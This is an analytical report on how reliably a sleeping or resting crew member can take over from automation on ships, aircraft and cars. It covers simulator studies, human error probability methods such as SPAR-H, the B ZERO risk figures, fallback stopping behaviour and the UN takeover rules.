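Speed was a reasonable thing to measure, because the 2023 review shows that sleep inertia generally affects speed more than accuracy. Fischer and colleagues cite that review for the opposite claim. The study's larger gap is in decision-making. The crews had to choose where to land in weather that left no obvious best option, but the researchers did not analyze those choices because the sample was too small.

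### Awake but out of touch

A person who has just woken up may be groggy and may not know what happened while they slept. A second experiment, in an A350 simulator in Munich, helps to separate these two problems because the "resting" pilots never slept. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, had them wait in a briefing room or coffee bar instead, so any trouble they had on returning must have come from something other than sleep.

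Nine crews each flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The pilot in command rested, and the other pilot flew alone and decided when to call for help. The pilot in command returned to the cockpit within a few minutes of the call but could only watch and be briefed for the first 15 minutes after it, before being allowed to act or join in decisions.

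Most crews did not keep to the fixed wait. The returning pilot started work too early in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs, for example by calculating landing distances or discussing where to divert. Pilots called the wait artificial, and captains found it hard to sit still while responsible for the flight. But several of the pilots at the controls liked being able to work through their checklists without interruption.

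Three pilots suggested letting the person who wakes up decide when he or she is ready. This would be easier to follow, but research on sleep inertia suggests that people often misjudge their own readiness. The experiment cannot show how pilots would behave after real sleep. They might be more willing to wait, or too groggy to remember the rule.

Waiting for the captain also adds risk. With both hydraulic systems failing and the aircraft displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible, one pilot kept flying toward Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, so that the captain could take part in the decision. Other pilots chose an airport with no one to check their reasoning.

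One of those choices was wrong. In the medical scenario, a pilot flying alone turned toward Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. After returning, the captain also asked for directions to Lisbon. The two noticed the mistake when they went through the decision together, and they diverted to Faro. The detour added only a few minutes, but Niedermeier and Buch point out that the mistake would have been more serious if the crew had not noticed it until the approach.

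The captain in that crew was awake the whole time, so sleep inertia did not contribute to his mistake. A returning captain in another crew also chose Lisbon at first, because he had missed a notice about the airport. Twenty minutes of recovery time would not prevent errors like these, but better information might.

In the hydraulic scenario, most returning pilots said the aircraft's status pages quickly showed them which systems had failed. They also rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the pilots who had been flying rated theirs. These ratings are hard to interpret because people do not know when they have missed something. Several pilots said they could see the aircraft's current state but not what had led to it or what their colleague had already done.

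### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. It is probably the best-known case of a pilot returning from a rest break in the middle of an emergency. The captain had left two copilots at the controls about eight minutes before ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after his return.

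He had been away for only about ten minutes, so he can hardly have been in deep sleep, and grogginess was probably not his main problem. He had not seen the airspeed readings fail or the nose go up. The stall warning had been sounding for nearly a minute, but it stopped within seconds of his return because the computers rejected the very low speeds as invalid. His colleagues told him they did not understand what was happening. He therefore had to diagnose the problem from instrument readings that made little sense to someone who had not seen the earlier events, and in less time than the masters in the Polish survey say they need to reach the bridge and get their bearings.

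Two pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout, so this was not an eMCO flight. But it shows that a fully qualified person can arrive quickly and still be too late to help.

### Bringing the returning person up to date

Airlines use a transition briefing to pass on information when pilots change over. For eMCO, Rutten and colleagues describe one briefing before the rest period and another after it. In the first, the pilots review the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something goes wrong. The A350 results suggest they should also discuss possible diversion airports and their weather. In the second, the pilot who has been flying reports what happened and the actions taken, and the two agree who will do what next.

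The second briefing matters most in an emergency, but it is also hardest to hold then, because the person who has to give it is also flying the aircraft and dealing with the failure. In the A350 study's hydraulic scenario, the researchers recorded a formal closing briefing for only three of the nine crews. Rutten and colleagues accept that crews may shorten or skip steps if the situation is urgent. EASA's guidance on controlled rest calls for an appropriate briefing but does not specify what it should cover.

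Even after a briefing, two people need time to work as a team again. The interrupted crews in the A320 experiment told Fischer and colleagues that this was difficult and took longer than usual, partly because the first officer had just woken up and partly because he had been out of touch for so long. The researchers had not given them a specific handover procedure, and a good one might have helped. The crews also thought that talking to each other might clear the grogginess faster than sitting silently for 20 minutes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

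It is also unclear how much it matters that the sleeper is on call. Some first officers in the A320 experiment said they rested less well because they knew their colleague was alone. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues, 2024) found very little evidence on the effects of being on call during rest in flight. Light, anxious sleep might make a pilot easier to wake and less groggy, but it would also give the pilot less of the rest that the sleep is meant to provide.

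One A350 captain suggested a box on the returning pilot's display that summarizes the situation. A similar summary on a ship with an empty bridge could show what triggered the alarm, how the other vessel has moved, and what the software has already tried. It would need to be short enough for a groggy reader to take in. The A350 crew discovered in conversation that Lisbon was closed, but a master alone on the bridge would have nobody to talk the decision through with, even with a very good display.

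## What probability of failure to assign to the person

A quantitative safety case must include the probability that the officer fails when needed. The officer may sleep through the alarm, reach the bridge too late, or arrive in time and do the wrong thing. Human reliability analysts call this a human error probability and enter it into fault trees and event trees alongside the failure rates of pumps and radars.

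### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree joins the causes of a failure, such as "nobody takes over", at gates. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. At an AND gate, all of them have to happen. For two independent causes with probabilities a and b,

P(a or b) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

P(a and b) = a × b

In the B ZERO risk analysis, Yildiz and colleagues put the chance that the alarm fails at 0.00108 and the chance of human error at 0.0232. The takeover fails if either occurs, which has a probability of 0.0243. They put the chance that the decision-making software fails at 0.0276. If an accident requires both the software and the takeover to fail, its probability is 0.00067, or about one in 1,500.

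An event tree works forward from a starting event, such as a blackout. It branches on whether each later event happens, such as another ship being on a collision course, the software avoiding it, or the officer taking over. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in a collision. A bow-tie analysis uses fault trees to calculate the probability at each branch of the event tree.

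The human error probability comes from a study of the task. IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project* describes a method for the oil and gas industry in which the analyst breaks the task into steps, identifies what could go wrong at each one and how the person might recover, and models how the errors combine. The analyst calculates a probability only after this analysis, by adjusting a standard value for the circumstances.

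### How SPAR-H adjusts the base rate

Petro-HRA took its calculation from SPAR-H, a method for nuclear power plants. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory say that both industry and regulators use SPAR-H widely. It starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, each with a multiplier. Three of them matter most for a sleeping officer.

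| Factor | Level | Multiplier for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Too little to succeed | Failure is certain |
| | About two-thirds of the average time needed | 10 |
| | Enough on average | 1 |
| | Up to twice the time needed, and more than 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| | More than twice the time needed, and more than 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 |
| | High | 2 |
| | Normal | 1 |
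| Fitness for duty | Unfit | Failure is certain |
| | Degraded | 5 |
| | Normal | 1 |

Because of the 30-minute minimum, a master with 20 minutes of warning gets no credit for having time to spare.

Multiplying several bad ratings together can produce a probability above 1. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

P = P₀M / [P₀(M − 1) + 1]

where P₀ is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers.

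In the fishing boat example, the master had eight minutes to turn the ship but needed 8.6 on average if asleep at the start. That falls between two of SPAR-H's levels for available time, and the cautious choice is the worse one, with a multiplier of 10. If stress is high (a multiplier of 2) and the analyst rates someone who has just woken as having degraded fitness (a multiplier of 5), the combined multiplier M is 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. The error probability is then 0.50 for diagnosis and 0.09 for action, which SPAR-H adds to get 0.59.

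| Master | Diagnosis | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, enough time | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Just woken, enough time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Awake, barely enough time | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Just woken, barely enough time | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

These numbers look more precise than they are. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, examined where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman had matched the time multipliers to a table in THERP, an older method. That table also gives an error probability of 0.5 when an operator has less than ten minutes after an alarm, but SPAR-H omits that level without explanation. Laumann and Rasmussen suggest adding a level for extreme time pressure with a multiplier of 50, which would raise the diagnosis figure for the just-woken master with eight minutes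 from 0.50 to 0.83.

An analyst using SPAR-H may count the same problem twice. The method includes time pressure under stress, although a shortage of time, which it rates separately, usually causes that pressure. In a study by Boring, analysts' ratings of time and stress for diagnosis had a correlation of 0.67, so those who rated one badly tended to rate the other badly too. A sleeping officer creates another overlap, because grogginess both increases the time the officer needs and reduces their fitness for duty. An analyst who has already added several minutes for slow thinking should not automatically apply the full fitness multiplier as well.

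### No factor for someone who has just woken

SPAR-H's fitness factor covers illness, fatigue, drugs and personal distractions, so its "degraded" rating multiplies the probability of failure by 5 whether the officer has a fever or woke up two minutes ago. No established method seems to have a multiplier calibrated on people who had just woken.

The reserve officers' planning exercise allows a crude check. Eight of the ten woken officers failed it, compared with three of the ten others. SPAR-H's correction formula multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding), and those odds were about nine times as high for the woken group. That is worse than a factor of 5, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to about 70. The groups also differed in ways other than waking.

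The wider evidence is not strong either. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write that many conventional methods lacked a strong data basis, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. For the NRC, they sorted data from experiments, simulator studies and accident records into 27 tables. One covers mental fatigue, which is related to sleep inertia but different from it.

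NRC training slides come closer to the problem by sketching a person's failure rate over the day, starting with a "warm-up 'need coffee' period", but the sketch has no numbers. The agency has also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, converts influences such as fatigue into error probabilities.

Newer experiments on alarms do not supply the missing data, because their operators start out awake and at the controls. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, deal with failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They tested whether the plant's logs of things like reaction times and silenced alarms could predict who would succeed. Ships could collect similar data whenever an alarm wakes someone, which would eventually provide a better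 basis for estimating the probability of failure than a multiplier meant for someone with a fever.

Until then, an analyst can estimate the parts separately. NRC's IDHEAS-ECA already separates the chance of being late from the chance of making a mistake, and waking can be a third part:

w = 1 − (1 − P_sleeps through)(1 − P_late)(1 − P_wrong)

Here w is the chance that the person on call fails, whether by sleeping through the alarm, being late, or making an error. The examples so far have assumed that the person sleeps through one alarm in 50, and SPAR-H gives a 0.11 chance of error for a just-woken master who has enough time. With 20 minutes of warning, the master was late for 0.3% of calls, so w is about 0.13. With eight minutes, the master was late half the time, so w is about 0.56. Both results are illustrations, because nobody has measured any of these three chances on crew woken at sea.

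### What B ZERO assumed

The B ZERO team estimated the risk of an unattended bridge without assigning a separate failure probability to someone who has just woken. Yildiz and colleagues identified 27 hazardous conditions from published research, regulations, expert advice and brainstorming, paying special attention to manual takeover. They built 63 fault trees to estimate how likely these conditions were, then used event trees to calculate the probability of collision and foundering (here, sinking in heavy weather), the most probable accidents on a route that covered only the open sea.

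Yildiz and colleagues compare only accident frequencies. They assume an accident would be equally severe on either kind of ship, since the design, fuel and number of people on board stay the same. They adapted the event trees for the conventional bridge from Jensen's 2015 master's thesis on uncrewed bulk carriers, and aligned their own event trees with these so they could compare the two step by step.

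These are some of the probabilities they used:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover fails, regular or emergency | 0.0479 |
| Emergency takeover fails | 0.0248 |
| Decision-making software fails | 0.0276 |
| Human error | 0.0232 |
| Takeover alarm fails | 0.00108 |
| Radar fails | 0.00104 |
| Sensing software fails | 0.00033 |

The software figures come from early component tests and expert opinion, and most of the others come from older literature. The sensing software has a lower failure probability than the radar. This may be because other sensors can back up the radar, but the software's figure allows for few failures caused by objects that no sensor shows clearly, such as a wooden fishing boat.

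For emergency takeover, human error and alarm failure combined gave 0.0243, almost all of the 0.0248. Yildiz and colleagues do not break the figure down, but it looks like an ordinary human error rate plus a small allowance for equipment. If so, it includes little or nothing extra for waking up. The 0.13 and 0.56 estimated above are about five and 23 times as high.

The main results are as follows.

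| Accident and starting event | Unattended bridge | Conventional bridge | Unattended bridge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, blackout | 3.44 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.17 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 times worse |
| Collision, machinery failure | 3.70 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 times better |
| **Collision, sum** | 7.14 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 times better |
| Foundering, blackout | 3.79 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.16 × 10⁻³ | 8 times better |
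| Foundering, machinery failure | 3.78 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.79 × 10⁻³ | 13 times better |
| **Foundering, sum** | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.96 × 10⁻³ | 10.5 times better |

Yildiz and colleagues describe the unattended bridge as an order of magnitude safer, except for collisions after a blackout. That is fair for foundering, but it overstates the difference for collisions. The two collision figures after a machinery failure differ by a factor of only three, though their different exponents make the gap look larger. For collisions overall, the factor is 1.7.

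The figures are useful only for comparison, which is all that Yildiz and colleagues intend. They do not say whether the figures are per voyage, per year or for some other period. If the figures were per voyage, a conventional ship would founder about once in 126 voyages, which is far too often to be realistic. Each event tree also includes a branch in which the blackout or machinery failure does not happen, so adding the two trees may count normal sailing twice.

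The foundering result is also less sensitive to sleep. Bad weather usually builds over hours, so there is time to wake the master, wait for the grogginess to pass and change course. The advantage is smallest for collisions, which can develop in minutes.

The blackout result arises because all of B ZERO's systems stop, including the one that should warn the crew, so they don't learn in time that another ship is on a collision course. On a conventional ship, an officer is already standing at the window when the power fails. An alarm with its own battery that sounds whenever it loses contact with the navigation system would help, although the officer would still have to wake up and get to the bridge.

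Yildiz and colleagues also used the Sobol method, which varies the inputs and calculates how much each contributes to the variation in the result. Among B ZERO's own components, takeover failure mattered most for collisions, whether the starting event was a blackout or a machinery failure. So the collision result depends heavily on the figure used for takeover failure, which probably doesn't account for sleep.

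In an event tree, the probability of a collision rises at most in proportion to the probability that the takeover fails. By this rough calculation, the unattended bridge's threefold advantage after a machinery failure could disappear only if the probability of takeover failure at least tripled, to about 0.14. The illustrative figure for a master with 20 minutes of warning is already close to 0.14, and the figure for eight minutes is far above it. The advantage might remain even at much higher values, because some paths to a collision do not involve a takeover, but the published results are not detailed enough to tell.

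The paper covers the first two steps of IMO's five-step Formal Safety Assessment, hazard identification and risk assessment. The remaining steps are to identify measures that reduce the risk, assess their costs and benefits, and make recommendations. The project does not seem to have published a later analysis that gives a sleeping officer a separate probability of failure.

### Is the automation an extra barrier?

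Yildiz and colleagues call B ZERO an "additional barrier", since an accident requires both the automation and the crew to fail.

A simplified model makes it possible to test this. Let p be the chance that an awake officer on the bridge fails to deal with a dangerous encounter, q the chance that the automation fails to deal with it, and w the chance that the person on call then fails too. The unattended bridge is safer if

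q × w < p

or, put differently, if w is less than p/q. The model ignores much of what is in B ZERO's trees, including the chance that the other ship gets out of the way.

Taking q = 0.0276 and p = 0.0232 from B ZERO, w could reach 0.84 before the advantage disappears. The person on call could fail five times out of six and the unattended bridge would still come out slightly ahead. On these numbers, the automation alone is almost as reliable as an awake officer, so even a very unreliable backup is enough to tip the balance. (The 0.0232 is a general figure for human error that also covers things like incorrect installation, so it is only a stand-in for p.)

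The result therefore depends mainly on q, which comes from early tests and expert opinion. The table shows how the result changes if the automation is less reliable, using the two illustrative values of w.

| Automation fails (q) | Highest w at which the unattended bridge is safer | With 20 minutes of warning (w = 0.13) | With eight minutes (w = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0276 | 0.84 | Safer | Safer |
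| 0.05 | 0.46 | Safer | Less safe |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | Safer | Less safe |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | Less safe | Less safe |
| 1 | 0.023 | Less safe | Less safe |

If the software fails in 5% of dangerous encounters instead of just under 3%, an eight-minute call is no longer good enough. In the last row, a blackout makes the automation certain to fail, so the person called from bed would have to be more reliable than an officer already on the bridge.

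The model also makes clear that w has to cover automation failures that trigger no alarm. If u is the share of failures that the system does not notice, and s is the chance that a person who does get the alarm fails, then

w = u + (1 − u)s

because nobody responds to an alarm that never sounds. With B ZERO's values for p and q and a person who fails half the time, the unattended bridge keeps its advantage until about 68% of the automation's failures are silent. If q is 0.05, it has already lost the advantage with no silent failures at all. Testing the software's ability to recognize its own mistakes may therefore be worth more than shaving a minute off the officer's response.

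Calling the automation an additional barrier is also slightly misleading, because the arrangement adds the software but removes the awake officer. If a ship had the same software and kept the officer on the bridge, both would fail with probability q × p in the simplified model, compared with q × w for the unattended bridge. With w at 0.13, the ship with the awake officer would be between five and six times safer. The difference might be smaller in practice, since an officer who trusts good software may stop paying attention. But the improvement over today's ships comes from the software, and nothing in the model suggests that leaving the bridge empty adds to it.

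### When one cause affects both

The simplified model works even when the automation and the person fail for related reasons, as long as w means the chance that the person fails *given that the automation has failed*. It is a mistake to measure w on ordinary nights and assume it applies on nights when the automation gets into trouble. The tests for independence are meant to catch this mistake, but the size of the resulting error is easy to underestimate.

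Suppose, using invented numbers, that it rains heavily in one encounter out of ten. The software fails 2% of the time in dry weather and 50% of the time in heavy rain, which clutters the radar picture. The person on call fails 5% of the time in dry weather and 50% of the time in heavy rain, because the other vessel is hard to find even from the bridge.

On average, the software fails in 6.8% of encounters and the person in 9.5%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0065, which looks three and a half times safer than the awake officer's 0.0232. But the correct calculation treats the two kinds of weather separately:

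0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0259

That is slightly worse than the awake officer. Nearly all the risk comes from the rainy encounters, which the averages hide. In general,

average of (q × w) = average q × average w + covariance of q and w

and the covariance is positive whenever the conditions that trouble the software also trouble the person. An operational envelope that excludes heavy rain would remove most of the risk in this example, provided the system notices the rain in time and wakes someone before conditions get too bad.

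Some causes do not just make both failures more likely but guarantee them. A power failure that stops the software and silences the alarm is one example. If such a cause is present in a share c of encounters, the chance that both fail is

c + (1 − c) × q × w

which can never be lower than c. With c at 1%, perfect software would still leave the ship failing in one encounter out of 100. At 2.3%, the unattended bridge could not beat the awake officer however good the software and the person on call were.

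### Scores instead of probabilities

Other projects avoid assigning the person a probability at all. Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS*, written with Japan's National Maritime Research Institute for the autonomous ship program MEGURI2040, relies on workshops of experts. They may include ship designers, navigators, marine engineers and specialists in human factors. For each accident scenario, the experts agree on a frequency index (FI) and a severity index (SI). Both are logarithmic, so adding them gives a risk index (RI):

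RI = FI + SI

In the procedure's example scales, a frequency index of 3 means about one event a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships, and each extra point means ten times as many. A severity index of 3 corresponds to one death. The group agrees in advance which scores are acceptable, which mean it should consider reducing the risk, and which mean the risk must be reduced.

Before the workshop, the designers have to describe the system, including how the automation and the crew divide the work, how control passes between them, and what happens when the automation can no longer handle the situation. The experts use this description to account for the crew's reliability when they judge how often an accident would happen, but they do not have to give that reliability a separate number.

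A logarithmic index of accident frequency suits a new design with no failure statistics, but it can hide a large difference in human performance. If the person on call fails 13% of the time rather than 5%, accidents become at most 2.6 times as frequent, which adds about 0.4 points to the index. A group that rounds to whole numbers might give both cases the same score. Even a rise from 5% to 50% would add at most one point.

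The procedure also covers only what differs from a conventional ship, on the grounds that conventional ships are already safe enough. An empty bridge is clearly a difference, but a workshop might not count waking the master at night as one, since officers already do it. The workshop could then overlook that the master would now arrive with no colleague there to explain the situation.

AUTOSHIP, a European project to which Yildiz and colleagues compare their results, also had experts score the hazards, in this case for an autonomous inland barge. Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues (2021) say in *A novel risk assessment process* that they relied on experts because there are no statistics for autonomous ships. They averaged the scores and used the standard deviation, a measure of how much the experts disagreed, to indicate uncertainty. Wide disagreement about the person on call would be a good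 reason to run a trial, but close agreement would be a weaker reason to skip one, because the experts may all be thinking of an officer who is awake.

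## What the system does if nobody responds

The risk also depends on what the ship does when the person on call fails to respond. Suppose the master sleeps through the alarm for the fishing boat. A ship that holds its course while the alarm keeps sounding will run the boat down, whereas one that stops by itself if nobody reaches the bridge in time will probably only be delayed, even though its master is just as unreliable.

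Let f be the chance that the fallback state fails to prevent the accident once the automation and the person have both failed. All three then fail with probability

q × w × f

where q is still the chance that the automation fails and w the chance that the person then fails too. Without a fallback, f is 1. The rough estimates of w were 0.56 with eight minutes of warning and 0.13 with 20 minutes. If the ship with eight minutes has a fallback that fails one time in ten, w × f is 0.056, less than half the figure for a ship with 20 minutes and no fallback. The value of f has to hold on the nights when the other two have already failed, which may be nights of heavy rain or a blackout.

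### A timer on the operator's response

Kvinnesland and colleagues include a fallback of this kind in their example of the ship with no valid voyage plan. If the operator ashore does not react to the chart's grounding alarm within a set time, the navigation system automatically holds the ship in position. They do not specify the time, and they treat the timer as part of the operator's barrier, so they do not give it a separate level.

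Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that an automatic command to hold position works only for some causes of failure, because it can depend on the equipment that failed, such as the navigation system. A separate supervisor with the authority to cut power to the thrusters would avoid that dependence, but the ship would then drift. Whether drifting is safe depends on where the ship is and what it is doing.

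A timer also leaves the person less time to respond, because stopping a ship usually takes more room than turning it. In the fishing boat example, the radar detects the boat at three miles and the ship must begin its turn at one. Suppose stopping has to begin at two miles. The timer must run out within four minutes, the time the ship takes to cover one mile at 15 knots. Waking alone took the master five minutes, so the ship would begin stopping before the master arrived. The designer could instead have the ship slow down as soon as the alarm sounds, which gives both the master and the software more time.

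### Stopping, drifting and flying on

A car can stop within seconds, but it may stop in a bad place. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco. In June 2022, more than half a dozen stopped in the middle of a street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the same behavior could block an ambulance or an evacuation. On a fast road, a car stopped in its lane could also be hit from behind.

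A ship has more options. Kvinnesland and colleagues list holding position, drifting with the thrusters idle, drifting after a shutdown, lying at anchor and being under tow. They want the designer to record which systems each option needs and what limits it, such as the sea state, visibility, fuel or whether the ship can anchor there. Their list draws on vessels whose computer-controlled thrusters can hold a fixed position. An ordinary cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder cannot hold its position, and the open ocean is too deep for anchoring, so it can realistically only slow down or stop and drift.

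How long a ship can safely drift depends mostly on what lies downwind. A ship drifting at two knots has five hours if the nearest danger is ten miles away, but only half an hour if it is one mile away. Traffic also matters, because a drifting ship cannot move away quickly and relies on other ships to avoid it. In heavy weather, a ship without propulsion may turn side-on to the waves and roll badly. Slowing down while keeping the bow toward the waves would be safer than stopping, but that requires working engines and steering.

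An airliner cannot stop in flight and wait for help. The autopilot can follow the route or fly in circles, but somebody has to choose an airport and prepare the aircraft to land before the fuel runs out. In extended minimum crew operations, the pilot at the controls can do this alone if the sleeping pilot does not wake. If the pilot at the controls has collapsed, the autopilot can keep flying, which gives more time for alarms or the cabin crew to wake the sleeping pilot. This could work over several hours of cruise, but it would not help with a fire.

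### Levels 3 and 4

The engineering society SAE's scale of automation levels, from 0 to 5, is the usual way to describe who handles a failure in a car. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching. According to UN Regulation No. 171, which covers level 2 systems, only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving.

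At level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4, the system has to reach a safe stop by itself if it can no longer drive. Thieme and colleagues give the example of rain that blinds a car's sensors. A level 4 car should detect that it has left its operational envelope and stop safely.

Level 3 requires a driver who is ready to take over, which rules out sleep. At level 4, a passenger can sleep because the safety case does not depend on anyone responding. A level 3 car may also stop if the driver does nothing, but its designer relies mainly on the driver's response and treats the stop as a backup. In SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for guidance on new UN rules, systems with and without a user to fall back on must both aim to stop in a safe location.

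The ship with the sleeping officer fits neither level. It relies on a person, as at level 3, but lets that person sleep, as at level 4. The designers try to make up for this by giving the officer a longer warning.

### The ten-second rule

The main international standard for level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. According to the United Nations treaty database, the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version allowed these systems to operate at up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h. Drivers may activate them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

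The car must continuously check that the driver is in the seat, has fastened the belt and is available to take over. The driver counts as available only if at least two separate signs have shown it within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples of these signs are using the car's controls, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movements of the head or body. The availability rule does not mention sleep, but a driver with closed eyes and a still body should fail it.

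When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or a failed sensor, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. Any film or game on the car's own screen must stop at the same moment. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response, and it may slow down.

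If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk maneuver, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the maneuver, but after a severe failure it may start immediately. The braking should normally stay below 4 m/s². At that limit, a car traveling at 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 163 meters to stop. Including the ten-second wait, it has to issue the demand more than half a kilometer before a motorway exit to stop before reaching it.

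The table shows the timeline for a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h. The warning and the demand come as late as the regulation allows, and the maneuver comes as early as it allows.

| Time since the last sign of availability | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Warns the driver |
| 45 seconds | Issues the transition demand |
| 49 seconds | Makes the demand more insistent, with a vibration or other physical signal |
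| 55 seconds | Starts the minimum risk maneuver |
| About 64 seconds | Comes to a standstill |

A car that follows these rules therefore treats sleep as a fault and sounds the alarm even if the road is clear, whereas on the ship with the empty bridge, sleep is normal and the alarm sounds only when something else goes wrong. The ten seconds are also much shorter than the 20 minutes Rødseth and colleagues suggest for a sleeping crew, and shorter than the 15 seconds given to the woken drivers in the simulator, who took over in time but then drove badly.

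A driver who only grabs the wheel after a transition demand does not automatically get control. The system first has to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. It can still hand over to a driver who steers or brakes firmly enough. A ship could use a similar check and keep its fallback running until the officer has done more than press a button.

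Where the car stops depends on its equipment. A car that can change lanes during the maneuver should head for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Other cars stop in their own lane. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes, so stopping in a lane, which is riskier, is mostly limited to slow traffic. Even a car that can change lanes may have to stop in its own if the next lane is full.

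### What carmakers and regulators allow

Regulation 157 sets requirements for the car and leaves the driver's duties to traffic law, so it does not directly permit or forbid sleep. A UN working group on driver availability discussed sleep early on. The British side remarked that "Sleeping cannot be solved yet," according to the group's undated notes, published by GlobalAutoRegs.

By contrast, the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, also on EUR-Lex, state that driver availability monitoring should not apply to these vehicles, because the safety case does not depend on a driver. The monitoring rules therefore do not require anyone inside to stay awake.

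The vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted global rules for driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are built around a safety case. One part of them, a new UN regulation, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

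The session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the new rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass/fail tests. The quality of the evidence therefore matters more, and two proposals from April 2026 show where it may be weak. For tests of the fallback response, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) asks manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but drops earlier references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer could meet this requirement with far fewer than the 299 tests needed to show a failure rate of one in 100.

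The other proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), concerns which failures a manufacturer must report. SAE points out that the draft requires no report if a car completes its stop in an "unsafe place", a term the rules do not define. A taxi that stops on streetcar tracks could then count as a successful fallback, and an estimate of f based on such reports would be too low.

Level 3 cars are becoming rarer in Europe. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with its S-Class, and that Stellantis shelved its program in 2025. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, worked only in narrow conditions and sold poorly. Manufacturers are liable while a level 3 system is driving, so they have a strong reason not to let the driver sleep.

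Drivers in China may not sleep at level 2 or level 3, according to *按照现在的交规，L3自动驾驶允许开车睡觉吗？* (座舱笔记, 2026). The article is AI-generated and is weak evidence on its own. It describes a car launch in November 2026 where the Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said people would be able to sleep once level 3 arrived. He then posted a correction about the level 2 car on sale. The planned level 3 system would wake the driver by tightening the seat belt and sounding the horn, and would allow about 20 seconds to take over.

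Some drivers fall asleep even though the rules forbid it. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked the national road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) counts dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada. Level 2 systems aren't designed for sleeping drivers, but these drivers show that a level 2 safety case also needs to cover what happens when nobody responds, because the better the car drives, the easier it is to nod off.

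### The Tempe crash and the safety driver

A person who is awake and at the controls can also fail as a barrier. In March 2018, a self-driving test car fatally struck a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Thieme and colleagues, citing the official investigation, call it the first recorded pedestrian death involving such a car. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not predict her path correctly or slow down. Its design relied on its safety driver to take over, but the driver was looking at her phone.

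The safety driver's failure to respond was fatal because the car had no effective fallback. The 5.6 seconds between detection and impact were plenty of time to brake. Thieme and colleagues present this as short notice, which is true for someone who first has to look up from a phone. But a car that brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as it detects someone 5.6 seconds ahead can stop in time from any speed up to about 160 km/h. A driver who was watching and took two seconds to react could have stopped from about 100 km/h.

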